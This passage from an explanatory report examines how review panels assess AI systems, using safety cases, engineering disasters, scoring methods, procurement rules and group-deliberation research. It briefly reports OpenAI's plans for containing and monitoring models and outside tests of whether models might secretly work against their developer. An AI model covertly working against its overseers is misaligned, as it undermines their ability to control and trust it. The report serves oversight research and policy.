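The average hid the tool's higher error rate for patients who don't share a language with their nurse. The tool depends on arrival notes, which tend to be short for these patients. It is wrong in 20% of their cases, so even if nurses caught two thirds of its mistakes, the error rate would be 20% × 1/3 = 6.7%, which is above the 5% that nurses manage alone.

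The reviewer then questions the two-thirds figure. The nurses in the simulation knew that the tool would make mistakes, but nurses on a busy night might simply accept its suggestions. They would also be reading the same short notes that led to the tool's mistakes, so they would probably catch fewer mistakes in the group where it makes the most. If they caught none, the error rate would be four times today's.

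None of this proves that the tool is dangerous, because with only 40 patients the gap between 6.7% and 5% is less than one person. But the developer has to support the claim, and the evidence doesn't support it for this group. The developer could limit the tool to patients who don't need an interpreter, or run it silently until there are enough cases to judge.

A developer could have found the problem earlier. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2025) advises makers of medical AI to set testable acceptance criteria early and to check performance across repeated runs, different parts of the data and subgroups of patients. Nemteanu and colleagues had not yet tried the framework on a real project.

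### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 would bring this kind of argument into the training of frontier models. OpenAI wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

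The documentation would cover how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors what the model does. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, another employee then writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a research lead or vice-president, and each of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company should be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

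On paper, this gives the head of safety more power over training than the Safety Advisory Group has over releases, since the group can only recommend. But the guidelines cover reinforcement learning and leave out both internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the plan but wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, so that one level of management would not hold all the power. He also doubted that following every guideline would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He reports that by 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and that Apollo Research, an outside assessor, had agreed to test four related claims about whether models might secretly work against the company.

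### Safety cases and confirmation bias

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will fall into confirmation bias, looking for evidence that it is safe and reading unclear evidence in its favour. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

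The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had produced most of the Nimrod fleet's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. The safety case was the best chance to find this danger, but the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and let its customer believe that the job was complete.

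The customer's willingness to accept such a document is as worrying as the document itself. A thick file in the right format can reassure a reviewer who doesn't check how many of its questions have answers. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on the danger. One accident can't show how often safety cases fail, since the ones that prevent accidents attract no inquiries.

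Defenders of safety cases reply that an organisation can assign a reviewer to argue the opposite case, which is the purpose of OpenAI's dissent report. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave studies with conflicting results about the death penalty to students who held firm views on it. Telling the students to be fair did little to reduce their bias, but they became much less biased when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

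Students judging a political question are in a very different position from engineers judging their own employer's product. A dissenter inside the company also needs time, access to the data, and confidence that objecting won't harm their career. Someone who works through the developer's list of risks may argue well about every item without noticing risks the list omits.

### Challenger and Columbia

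On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued by teleconference against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings in the booster joints, so the rings would seal too slowly to hold back hot gas. They prepared 13 charts in a few hours and recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far. Gas had leaked past seals on that flight, but also on one at 75°F (24°C), which weakened their case. Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation after a private discussion, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

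The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found a basic flaw in the managers' analysis, which compared only the flights with O-ring damage. Among those flights, temperature seemed to make little difference. Including the undamaged flights shows that damage was more common at lower temperatures. It occurred on all three launches below 61°F and on four of the 21 warmer launches.

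In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, blamed the charts. He argued that the engineers had reached the right conclusion but never plotted damage against temperature for all the launches. He drew that chart himself, and it showed that the temperature forecast for Challenger was far outside the range of previous launches.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers on the call, and his co-authors Robison, Hoeker and Young answered Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). They argued that the engineers did not have all the temperature data that night. They also said that Tufte's chart mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and combined different kinds of damage when the engineers' argument was about gas getting past the seals.

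The reply is a good defence of the engineers, who could not plot figures they didn't have. But the commission's point still holds, because managers could have asked about the undamaged flights before they treated the warm leak as a counterexample. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, estimated from the earlier flights that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F (about −1°C), compared with 2% at 60°F. A fuller analysis would therefore have given managers a strong reason to wait, but it would not have shown that disaster was certain, and they would still have had to decide how much risk to accept.

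Thiokol engineers later testified that they had felt expected to prove the Challenger launch unsafe. In a safety case, whoever wants to go ahead must show that doing so is safe, so missing data would have counted against launching.

Seventeen years later, insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. While the crew was in orbit, engineers briefed NASA on the likely damage. According to the title of one slide, data from tests on the shuttle's protective tiles indicated "conservatism", which suggests a margin of safety. A line near the bottom gave the volume of the foam in the tests as 3 cubic inches and the estimated volume of the piece that hit Columbia as 1,920. The tests provided little reassurance about a piece 640 times as large. Columbia broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died.

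The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) included Tufte's analysis of the slide in its report. The Board said it was easy to understand how a senior manager could read the slide and "not realize that it addresses a life-threatening situation". It also criticised NASA's habit of using slides instead of technical papers. The most important number was in the briefing, but readers could easily miss it. A clearer slide might not have saved the crew, since managers had already turned down requests for pictures of the wing.

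### Framing and order

Investigators studied both shuttle disasters knowing how they had ended, which makes a warning look clearer than it did at the time. Experiments avoid that problem by giving people the same facts in different forms. The best of these experiments come from medicine.

*Evidence Based Purchasing* (Fahey, Griffiths and Peters, 1995) surveyed members of English health authorities, which decided what care to pay for. Of the 182 members sent a questionnaire, 140 replied. The questionnaire presented one breast-screening result in four ways and one heart-rehabilitation result in four ways, as if each version came from a different programme. For example, screening gave a relative reduction of 34% in deaths from breast cancer, but an absolute reduction of about 0.06 percentage points, because few women died of the disease with or without screening. Members were significantly more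 willing to pay when they saw the relative reduction. Only three of the 140 realised that the figures described the same results.

Doctors choosing between treatments also show this effect. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked physicians to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When physicians saw the chance of surviving, including 90% in the first month after surgery, 84% chose surgery, compared with 50% when they saw the chance of dying.

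People in both studies answered alone, and a panel that discusses the figures might notice the framing. Still, the effects are large enough to matter for AI reviews. For instance, Astra's 91.5% refusal rate also means it failed to refuse about one in twelve of the requests meant to trick it. A panel can easily ask for both versions of a figure, along with the raw numbers.

The evidence that the order of cases affects judgement is weaker. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero just before a break, then returned to about 65%. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) replied that the order wasn't random, since prisoners without lawyers, who usually lost, tended to be heard last before a break. The 1,112 rulings therefore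 give a panel reviewing AI systems little reason to worry about where a system comes on the agenda.

### A hearing the developer does not control

A panel can reduce the developer's influence over the presentation by hearing from other people. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee did this at a public online meeting on 6 November 2025 about mental health devices that use generative AI. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, explained at the start that the meeting was about medical devices, not the generative AI tools already widely available to the public.

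FDA's *Agenda* (2025) put a statement on members' conflicts of interest before any evidence. The head of the FDA's device centre then made opening remarks, and agency staff presented the FDA's view of the products. The programme allowed time for clarifying questions before the committee's own discussion. Members of the public, including people from industry, could also speak, and the FDA transcript lists the chief executive of a company called Gray Sky AI among them. Written comments sent by 17 October went to committee members before the meeting, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA panel to review use of AI mental health devices*.

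The committee saw considerable promise in the devices. According to ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025), it also warned that people are susceptible to what an AI tells them, that suicidal thoughts are hard to monitor, and that long-term use could have its own effects. Psychiatric Times' *FDA Committee Meets on Generative AI Digital Mental Health Devices* (2025) adds privacy and the involvement of healthcare providers to these concerns. The law firm AGG, in *Paranoid Android*, identified the themes of evidence standards, labelling, monitoring, and what a device should do in a crisis.

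These conclusions are broad because the committee discussed a whole class of products. It had no single developer's test results to question, unlike FDA committees that vote on a particular drug or device. The meeting therefore shows how a panel can hear from several sides, but gives little evidence of how well the format exposes a weak application.

The FDA also shaped the discussion by writing the questions. It introduced them as a developer could have, by describing the mental health crisis in the United States and the shortage of people to treat it, and suggesting that new devices might help (FDA, 2025).

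## How a panel compares competing designs

Most AI panels judge one system at a time. UW Health's committee, the Mayo Clinic's board and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group each receive a single proposal and measure it against some standard, such as a capability threshold. Choosing among several systems is a different task, since the best of them may still be unsafe, and a system that meets every standard may be worse than an alternative the panel never saw. A panel reviewing one proposal rarely asks whether the developer could have built something safer for the same purpose.

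Panels compare systems mostly during purchasing, such as when a government agency invites bids or a hospital chooses among vendors' tools. AI companies also compare options when they choose a version of a model or a form of release, as OpenAI did with Astra. Developers often make such choices before a panel gets involved, so the panel sees only the option they chose.

### Weights, minimums and head-to-head comparison

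Suppose three designs compete for the same job, and reviewers score each out of 10. The figures are invented.

| Design | Usefulness | Safety | Ease of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 5 |

In weighted scoring, the panel gives each criterion a weight based on its importance, multiplies each design's scores by those weights and adds up the results. With weights of 0.5 for usefulness, 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for oversight, A gets 10 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.2 = 7.4. B gets 7.0 and C gets 6.7, so A wins.

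This method lets a strength make up for a weakness. A scores three points higher than B on usefulness, which adds 1.5 to its total, and three points lower on safety, which subtracts only 0.9. Someone who thinks that no amount of usefulness makes up for a safety score of 4 will also want a minimum requirement. If every design must score at least 5 on safety, A is eliminated and B wins.

The weights matter just as much. With 0.3 for usefulness, 0.5 for safety and 0.2 for oversight, the totals for A, B and C are 6.2, 7.0 and 7.3, so C wins. Any of the three designs can win without a change in the scores, and sometimes a small change in the weights is enough. If oversight stays at 0.2 and usefulness and safety share the remaining 0.8, C wins with usefulness at 0.39, B wins at 0.42 and A wins at 0.44. Few panels could justify choosing 0.42 over 0.44.

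A panel should set the weight of each criterion and any minimum requirements before it sees the designs. Otherwise it can pick a favourite and then choose weights that justify it, perhaps without noticing. Reviewers sometimes learn from the designs what they should have asked for. If so, they can change the criteria openly and let everyone submit again, which is slow but treats the competitors alike.

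Minimums have a weakness too, because they are only as reliable as the measurements behind them. If the minimum for safety is 5, a design that scores 4.9 fails and one that scores 5.1 passes, although two careful testers could easily disagree by more than 0.2 when scoring the same design.

In pairwise comparison, reviewers take two designs at a time and say which is better. This helps when nobody can say what a safety score of 7 means. If each criterion counts as one vote, B beats A on safety and oversight, and beats C on usefulness and oversight, so B wins. But the method ignores the size of the gaps. C's five-point lead over A in safety counts for no more than A's one-point lead over C in oversight. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from three pairs for three designs to 190 for 20. Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at Berkeley launched in 2023, spreads this work across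 the public by asking visitors to choose between answers from two unnamed chatbots. Its rankings mostly reflect which answers people like, which is a poor guide to safety.

### When the order of votes picks the winner

Panel members disagree, though this section has so far treated the panel as one person with one set of weights. Social choice theory studies how to turn differing preferences into a single decision. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to the choices made in building an AI system, beginning with whether to build it. They argue that people usually combine preferences over these choices implicitly or not at all. Their framework is conceptual, and they don't test it on a working panel.

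The French mathematician Condorcet described one of the theory's basic problems in 1785, and it can arise with the three designs above. Suppose three members accept every score in the first table but weigh the criteria differently.

| Member | Weights (usefulness, safety, oversight) | A | B | C | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 6.7 | A, B, C |
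| Second | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | B, C, A |
| Third | 0.5, 0.45, 0.05 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.3 | C, A, B |

Two of the three members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each design loses a majority vote to one of the others.

Suppose the chair holds a vote between two designs, then a second vote between the winner and the third design. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. If A faces C first, C wins and then loses to B. The design that enters last always wins, so the chair can choose the outcome by choosing the order, even when every member votes honestly.

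If three members ranked three designs at random, a cycle would occur one time in 18. Real preferences are not random, and the chance of a cycle depends on the options. A cycle among three options requires each option to be some member's last choice. When the options are full release, limited release and no release, few members are likely to rank limited release last, so a cycle is unlikely. Cycles are more likely when designs differ on several criteria at once.

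A panel can protect itself by comparing every pair of designs before it declares a winner and by agreeing in advance how to break a cycle. It could average the members' total scores, which here gives B 7.0, C 6.9 and A 6.8, but a member who expects this can exaggerate scores to help a favourite. These problems don't arise when a panel votes yes or no on a single system, whether by majority, unanimity or veto, but they can once it adds a third option, "yes, with conditions".

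### Ontario's comparison of AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and writes the notes. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, compared rival scribes to draw up a recommended list from which doctors and other clinicians could buy. The list took effect in April 2025. Clinicians may still buy scribes that are not on it.

Vendors first declared that their products met the mandatory requirements. Evaluators then scored the vendors out of 530 points, and any vendor with at least 371, or 70%, could join the list of approved vendors. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives the points available and the average score of 20 approved vendors. The percentages in the last column are calculated from those figures.

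| Criterion | Maximum | Average | Share earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 86% |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 | 69% |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| General security controls | 63 | 45 | 71% |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Outside security audit report | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 | 89% |
| Clinical format | 47 | 43 | 91% |
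| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Total | 530 | 405 | 76% |

Accuracy was worth 4% of the points, and presence in Ontario was worth 30%. No criterion in the second stage had a minimum score, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy, bias and everything related to security and still reach 407, well above the pass mark. A vendor with no presence in Ontario could reach 371 at most, and only with full marks for everything else, so local presence was close to a minimum requirement.

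To test accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated appointments, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Nine of the 20 approved products made things up, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Yet the average vendor lost only eight points for accuracy.

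The test was also easy to game. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them. A vendor could still run a recording several times and send in the best result, so the auditor recommended live demonstrations.

Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy, bias, security and privacy more weight. It argued that the mandatory and scored criteria together gave them enough, but it agreed to set minimums in future. Its argument is weaker because nobody checked the mandatory stage properly. Vendors had to provide at least one recognised security certification, according to Supply Ontario's own summary, *Tender-20123*, but the auditor found that 11 of the 20 had submitted none. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), doctors who use scribes considered this reliance on vendors' unverified claims more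 significant than the invented notes that made the headlines.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that the errors had occurred in testing and not with patients (Canadian HR Reporter, *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). That is a fair point about harm, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the selection. The test was meant to separate good products from bad ones, and all 20 approved products made errors in it. Because the auditor published only averages, outsiders can't work out which vendors would have failed if accuracy had counted for more.

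### US federal source selection

Ontario added up points and applied a pass mark. Large US defence purchases rely more on judgement, but several groups divide the judging and losing bidders can challenge the result. The procedure applies to aircraft as well as software, so most experience with it comes from outside AI.

1. The agency writes a plan with its criteria and evaluation methods. At the Defense Intelligence Agency, the official who will make the final choice must approve the plan before the agency invites bids.
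2. The invitation tells bidders what the agency will evaluate and how important each factor is. Under *Subpart 15.3* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, price must always be a factor, and the factors together must allow a meaningful comparison.
3. An evaluation board rates each bid against the invitation. Defence evaluators use labels such as "outstanding" and "marginal" instead of points, and they normally don't rank the bids against one another.
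4. For the largest purchases, an advisory council of senior staff compares the bids and recommends a winner.
5. The agency may choose at once, or first negotiate with the leading bidders and let them revise their offers.
6. The deciding official makes an independent choice and records the reasons, including why a better bid was worth a higher price.
7. Losing bidders can ask for an explanation and file a protest.

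Smaller agencies merge some of these roles. Under *Subpart 2015.3* of the federal purchasing rules, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission panel reports to the contracting officer, who makes the choice.

The board and the council are separate so that evaluators, who don't rank bids, have less opportunity to adjust a rating to put a favourite ahead. Publishing the factors in advance also limits the officials. The Department of Health and Human Services allows changes to the factors only by formal amendment, according to *Part IV—Representations and instructions* (2015), CustomsMobile's copy of the department's rule.

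However, agencies often state the importance of factors in words, which can fit many different weights. If an agency announced in advance that usefulness mattered most, then safety, then ease of oversight, any of the three designs in the example above could still win. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 favour A, weights of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.20 favour B, and weights of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 favour C, all with the same order of importance. Without exact weights, the written reasons have to explain how much each factor counted.

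Losing bidders can challenge those reasons by filing a bid protest with the agency, a federal court or the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and normally rules within 100 days. GAO checks whether the evaluation was reasonable and followed the published criteria, but it doesn't pick a new winner. In the 2024 fiscal year it upheld 16% of the protests it decided on their merits, while about half of all protesters obtained some relief, often because the agency chose to correct its own decision. Only competitors can file a bid protest, so the process isn't open to a patient or member of the public who fears that the winning system is unsafe.

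The government is rewriting the rules. Agencies began using interim versions after a presidential order in April 2025 to simplify them. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, told staff at the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, to follow the new version from 3 November 2025. Nearly all federal agencies have adopted interim versions, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The government proposed a permanent version on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October, but gave no date for a final rule.

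The interim text keeps the published factors, the deciding official, the explanations to losing bidders and the protests. It also describes how an agency can choose the technically best bid if its price is fair, or narrow the field in phases. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) notes that a demonstration can count as a separate factor, which would suit AI tools. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* (2026) describes another proposal, which sets agencies a 35-day target for protests they handle themselves.

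Rule changes could make comparisons less even. An agency must still negotiate with every bidder it keeps in contention, but it may then return to one of them without returning to the rest. In *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15*, Edwards complains that the drafters haven't made clear what kind of negotiation they want.

The other change narrows the meaning of "deficiency", which used to cover a combination of weaknesses that made failure unacceptably likely. Under the proposal, a bid is deficient only if it fails a material term of the invitation, according to National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026). An agency could still give a risky AI system a poor rating, but if it wants to rule the system out, it would be wise to write the safety minimum into the invitation. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set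 standards for AI* (2026) reports that, as of late October 2026, no federal purchasing rule governed how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids.

### EU design contests

A US evaluation board knows who made each bid and usually has to consider the bidder's record on earlier contracts. Under the European Union's 2014 procurement directive, public bodies can instead hold a design contest, in which a jury ranks competing plans without knowing who submitted them. Public bodies use these contests mainly for buildings and town planning, but the directive also mentions data processing, so they could hold one for the design of an AI system.

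The public body first publishes a notice with the criteria. Competitors then submit their entries, which stay anonymous until the jury has reached its decision. Every juror must be independent of the competitors, and if competitors need a particular professional qualification, at least a third of the jurors must have it or an equivalent. The jury judges the entries only on the published criteria. All the jurors sign a report that ranks the entries, with remarks on each one and any points that need clarifying. The jury can question the competitors, and someone must keep full minutes of the exchange. The public body can then award prizes, negotiate a contract with the winner, or do both.

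By signing the report, each juror commits to a ranking and to reasons written before anyone learned who had submitted each design. Anonymity stops a famous company from winning on reputation and makes favouritism harder.

Anonymous judging also has a drawback for AI. A system's safety depends partly on who runs it, how quickly they fix faults and whether they have concealed problems before, and jurors can't learn any of this from an anonymous entry. They might also recognise a well-known model from its writing style. A panel could rank the designs without names, then check the winner's record before signing anything.

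### NIST's cryptography competitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen encryption methods by inviting anyone to attack the candidates. In 1997 it asked for a replacement for the ageing Data Encryption Standard. It accepted 15 designs in 1998, all published in full, and cryptographers spent a year looking for flaws and measuring speed. NIST cut the field to five in 1999, took more comments, and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgian cryptographers. Rijndael is now the Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects much of the world's internet traffic.

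NIST considered weighted scoring and rejected it. Nechvatal and colleagues explain in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2000) that the selection team thought many of the criteria were too subjective, so any scores would have been open to dispute. The team instead compared the finalists in words and published its reasoning. This suggests that a comparison can be fair without a formula, although hundreds of experts could check NIST's reasoning against their own results, and most panels don't have that advantage.

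A later NIST process shows why several rounds are worth the time. In 2016 NIST invited designs that could withstand future quantum computers, and 69 entered the first round. One of them, Rainbow, became a finalist in 2020 after two rounds. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed that he could break one version of it in a weekend on a laptop. Another design, SIKE, advanced to a fourth round that July, and within weeks two researchers broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. Experts had studied both designs for years before these attacks, so a single round of review would probably have missed the flaws.

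AI systems are harder to compare this way than ciphers. A cipher doesn't change once its designers publish it, whereas companies keep most leading AI models secret and update them often. A successful attack on a cipher is usually beyond argument, but people may disagree about whether an AI system's bad answer amounts to a failure. The first competition also took almost four years, longer than most AI products stay current. Even so, a buyer could test more thoroughly than Ontario, which used two recordings to test accuracy. It could publish its test method, let outsiders attack the finalists and run a second round on fresh cases.

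## How discussion changes what panel members think

Most panels talk before they decide. Unlike a count of private opinions, discussion allows members to pool their knowledge, so that a lawyer learns what a nurse knows about night shifts, and to correct one another's mistakes, such as a misread table. Both depend on people saying things their colleagues haven't heard, but members dwell on what everyone already knows. Early speakers may sway later ones, junior members may defer to senior ones, and a group that leans one way can end up leaning further.

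Most of the evidence comes from experiments with students and from panels that judge research grants and conference papers.

### The hidden-profile experiment

In a hidden profile, the facts in favour of the best option are scattered among the members, so each member alone prefers a worse one. The group can find the best option only by pooling what its members know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) created this situation by having groups of four students at Miami University in Ohio choose among three imaginary candidates for student president.

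The researchers wrote 16 facts about each candidate, and other students had rated beforehand how desirable such facts were. Candidate A was the best, with twice as many positive facts as B or C. In some groups every member read all the facts, while in others each member read only some of them, selected so that A looked weak and B looked strong.

| Candidate | Whole file (positive, neutral, negative) | What each member read |
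|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 4 |
| B | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 5, 1 |
| C | 4, 8, 4 | 1, 8, 1 |

Each member read about all of A's weaknesses but only two of A's eight strengths, a different two for each member. They all read about all of B's strengths, but each read about a different one of B's four weaknesses. Together, the four members had the complete file. The researchers also warned all the students that their colleagues might know things they didn't.

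When every member had the full file, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. When the researchers split the facts among members, only 18% of 38 groups did. One split made members lean towards B, and another divided them between B and C. Stasser and Titus expected the conflict to make the divided groups examine the facts more closely, but only 12% of them chose A, compared with 24% of the groups that leaned towards B. In the groups that leaned towards B, discussion raised the share of members who preferred B from 61% to 75%.

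Stasser and Titus offer two explanations. A fact is more likely to come up when four people know it than when one does, because any of the four can mention it. People also argue for the option they already like, so they tend to mention facts that support it. Memory tests after the discussion fit this account. Members of the groups with split facts remembered more of the winner's strengths, which most of them had read about beforehand, but not significantly more of its weaknesses.

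The students had nothing at stake and handed in their sheets before they talked, whereas a panel reviewing an AI system can consult the file during its discussion. Still, the result has held up well. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. Groups also mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by two standard deviations.

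Discussing shared information more doesn't seem to improve a group's decision. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

### A fatal flaw that one member knows about

Suppose four people at a hospital review a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The facts and probabilities here are invented.

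| Fact | Who knows it |
|---|---|
| It answered 96% of test questions correctly | All four |
| Patients in a pilot liked it | All four |
| It works at night, when the phone line is closed | All four |
| It costs less than the phone line | All four |
| It sometimes takes 20 seconds to answer | All four |
| It gives the adult dose when a parent asks about a child | The pharmacist |

The pharmacist found the dosing error while trying a few questions of her own. Anyone who knows only the first five facts will want to approve the chatbot until they learn the sixth.

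Suppose each member who knows a fact has a 40% chance of mentioning it. If *n* members know it, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.6ⁿ. That is 87% for a fact all four members know, but 40% for the dosing error, which only the pharmacist knows. If she already favours approval and assumes the developer will fix the error, her chance of mentioning it might fall to 20%. Four times out of five, the panel would then approve the chatbot without hearing about the error.

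A dosing error is easier to deal with than the students' problem, which no single fact settled. The pharmacist could probably end the discussion of a dosing error with one clear sentence. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) reports on a meta-analysis of 72 studies in which groups did better on problems with a correct answer than on questions of judgement.

A flaw is harder to notice when it consists of two facts that look harmless separately. On a panel reviewing a hospital chatbot, the security engineer may know that the hospital deletes chat logs after a week, and the pharmacist may know that dosing mistakes usually come to light after a month. Only someone who hears both facts will realise that the hospital couldn't trace a mistake back to the chatbot.

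### Early speakers, senior members and extreme views

Older laboratory research found that the first solution proposed in a meeting predicted the group's decision better than the members' private opinions did. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, looked for the same effect at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference. They randomly divided 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed into two groups. For one group, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and the most critical one to follow. For the other group, they reversed the order. The first speaker's opinion had no detectable effect on whether the conference accepted a paper.

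The ICML reviewers had written their reviews beforehand, exchanged messages online and didn't know one another's names. The trial is good news for panels that work this way, but the older findings may be a better guide to live meetings where a vice-president might speak first and nobody has written a review beforehand.

Rank can matter as much as order. Torrance (1954), in *Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decision Making in Permanent and Temporary Three-Man Groups*, gave problems to bomber crews and found that crews were more likely to adopt a correct answer when the pilot proposed it than when the gunner did. At an AI company, the person who ran the tests may be the most junior in the room, and may stay quiet out of fear of punishment or because they assume a senior colleague knows better. Collins, in *Group deliberation*, adds that people rarely volunteer facts against their own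 side, citing a study of more than 500 mock jury trials in which the experimenters never saw anyone do so.

Discussion can also push a group towards an extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries. When jurors rated how severely to punish a company, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. When they set damages in dollars, the jury's figure was usually higher than its median member had wanted beforehand. Discussion also made the awards more erratic.

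One explanation is that members who lean the same way often have different reasons, so each of them hears new arguments for the same side. Becoming more confident as a result can be reasonable. If four reviewers have each found a different weakness in a chatbot, they should be more worried after the meeting than before. But it is a mistake for members to become more confident just because they heard the same fact repeated.

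### How far expert panels agree

If discussion brings panels closer to the truth, separate panels should agree more after discussing the same case. *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The researchers formed four panels and drew each panel's cases from the same pool of 25 cancer research applications. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

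After discussion, each panel had reached a consensus, but the consensus differed from panel to panel. Agreement within panels rose from an average of 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 afterwards, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05.

In the recordings, for example, two panels discussed the same application, which each panel's assigned reviewers had given an average score of 3.0 on the NIH scale of 1 (best) to 9. In one panel, the three reviewers were about to settle on 4 when the chair remarked that the concerns were serious and that 4 was "a very high score". All three changed to 5, and the application's final score, which is the panel's average multiplied by 10, was 50. In the other panel, it was 30.

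Four panels are a small sample, and only 12 applications were discussed by more than one of them. Every application had won funding, either at the first attempt or after revision, so the reviewers were mostly distinguishing between good applications. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), the same team's second paper, examined individual ratings by 43 reviewers and found no agreement about the quality of 25 applications. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score, although one of the researchers told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that individual reviewers were consistent with themselves.

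Reviewers appear to agree more in larger collections of reviews. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average reliability between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.75 counts as good. Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers who habitually differed from their colleagues, so a funder would gain little by replacing them. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research* found high agreement before and after discussion, perhaps partly because most of the proposals were strong.

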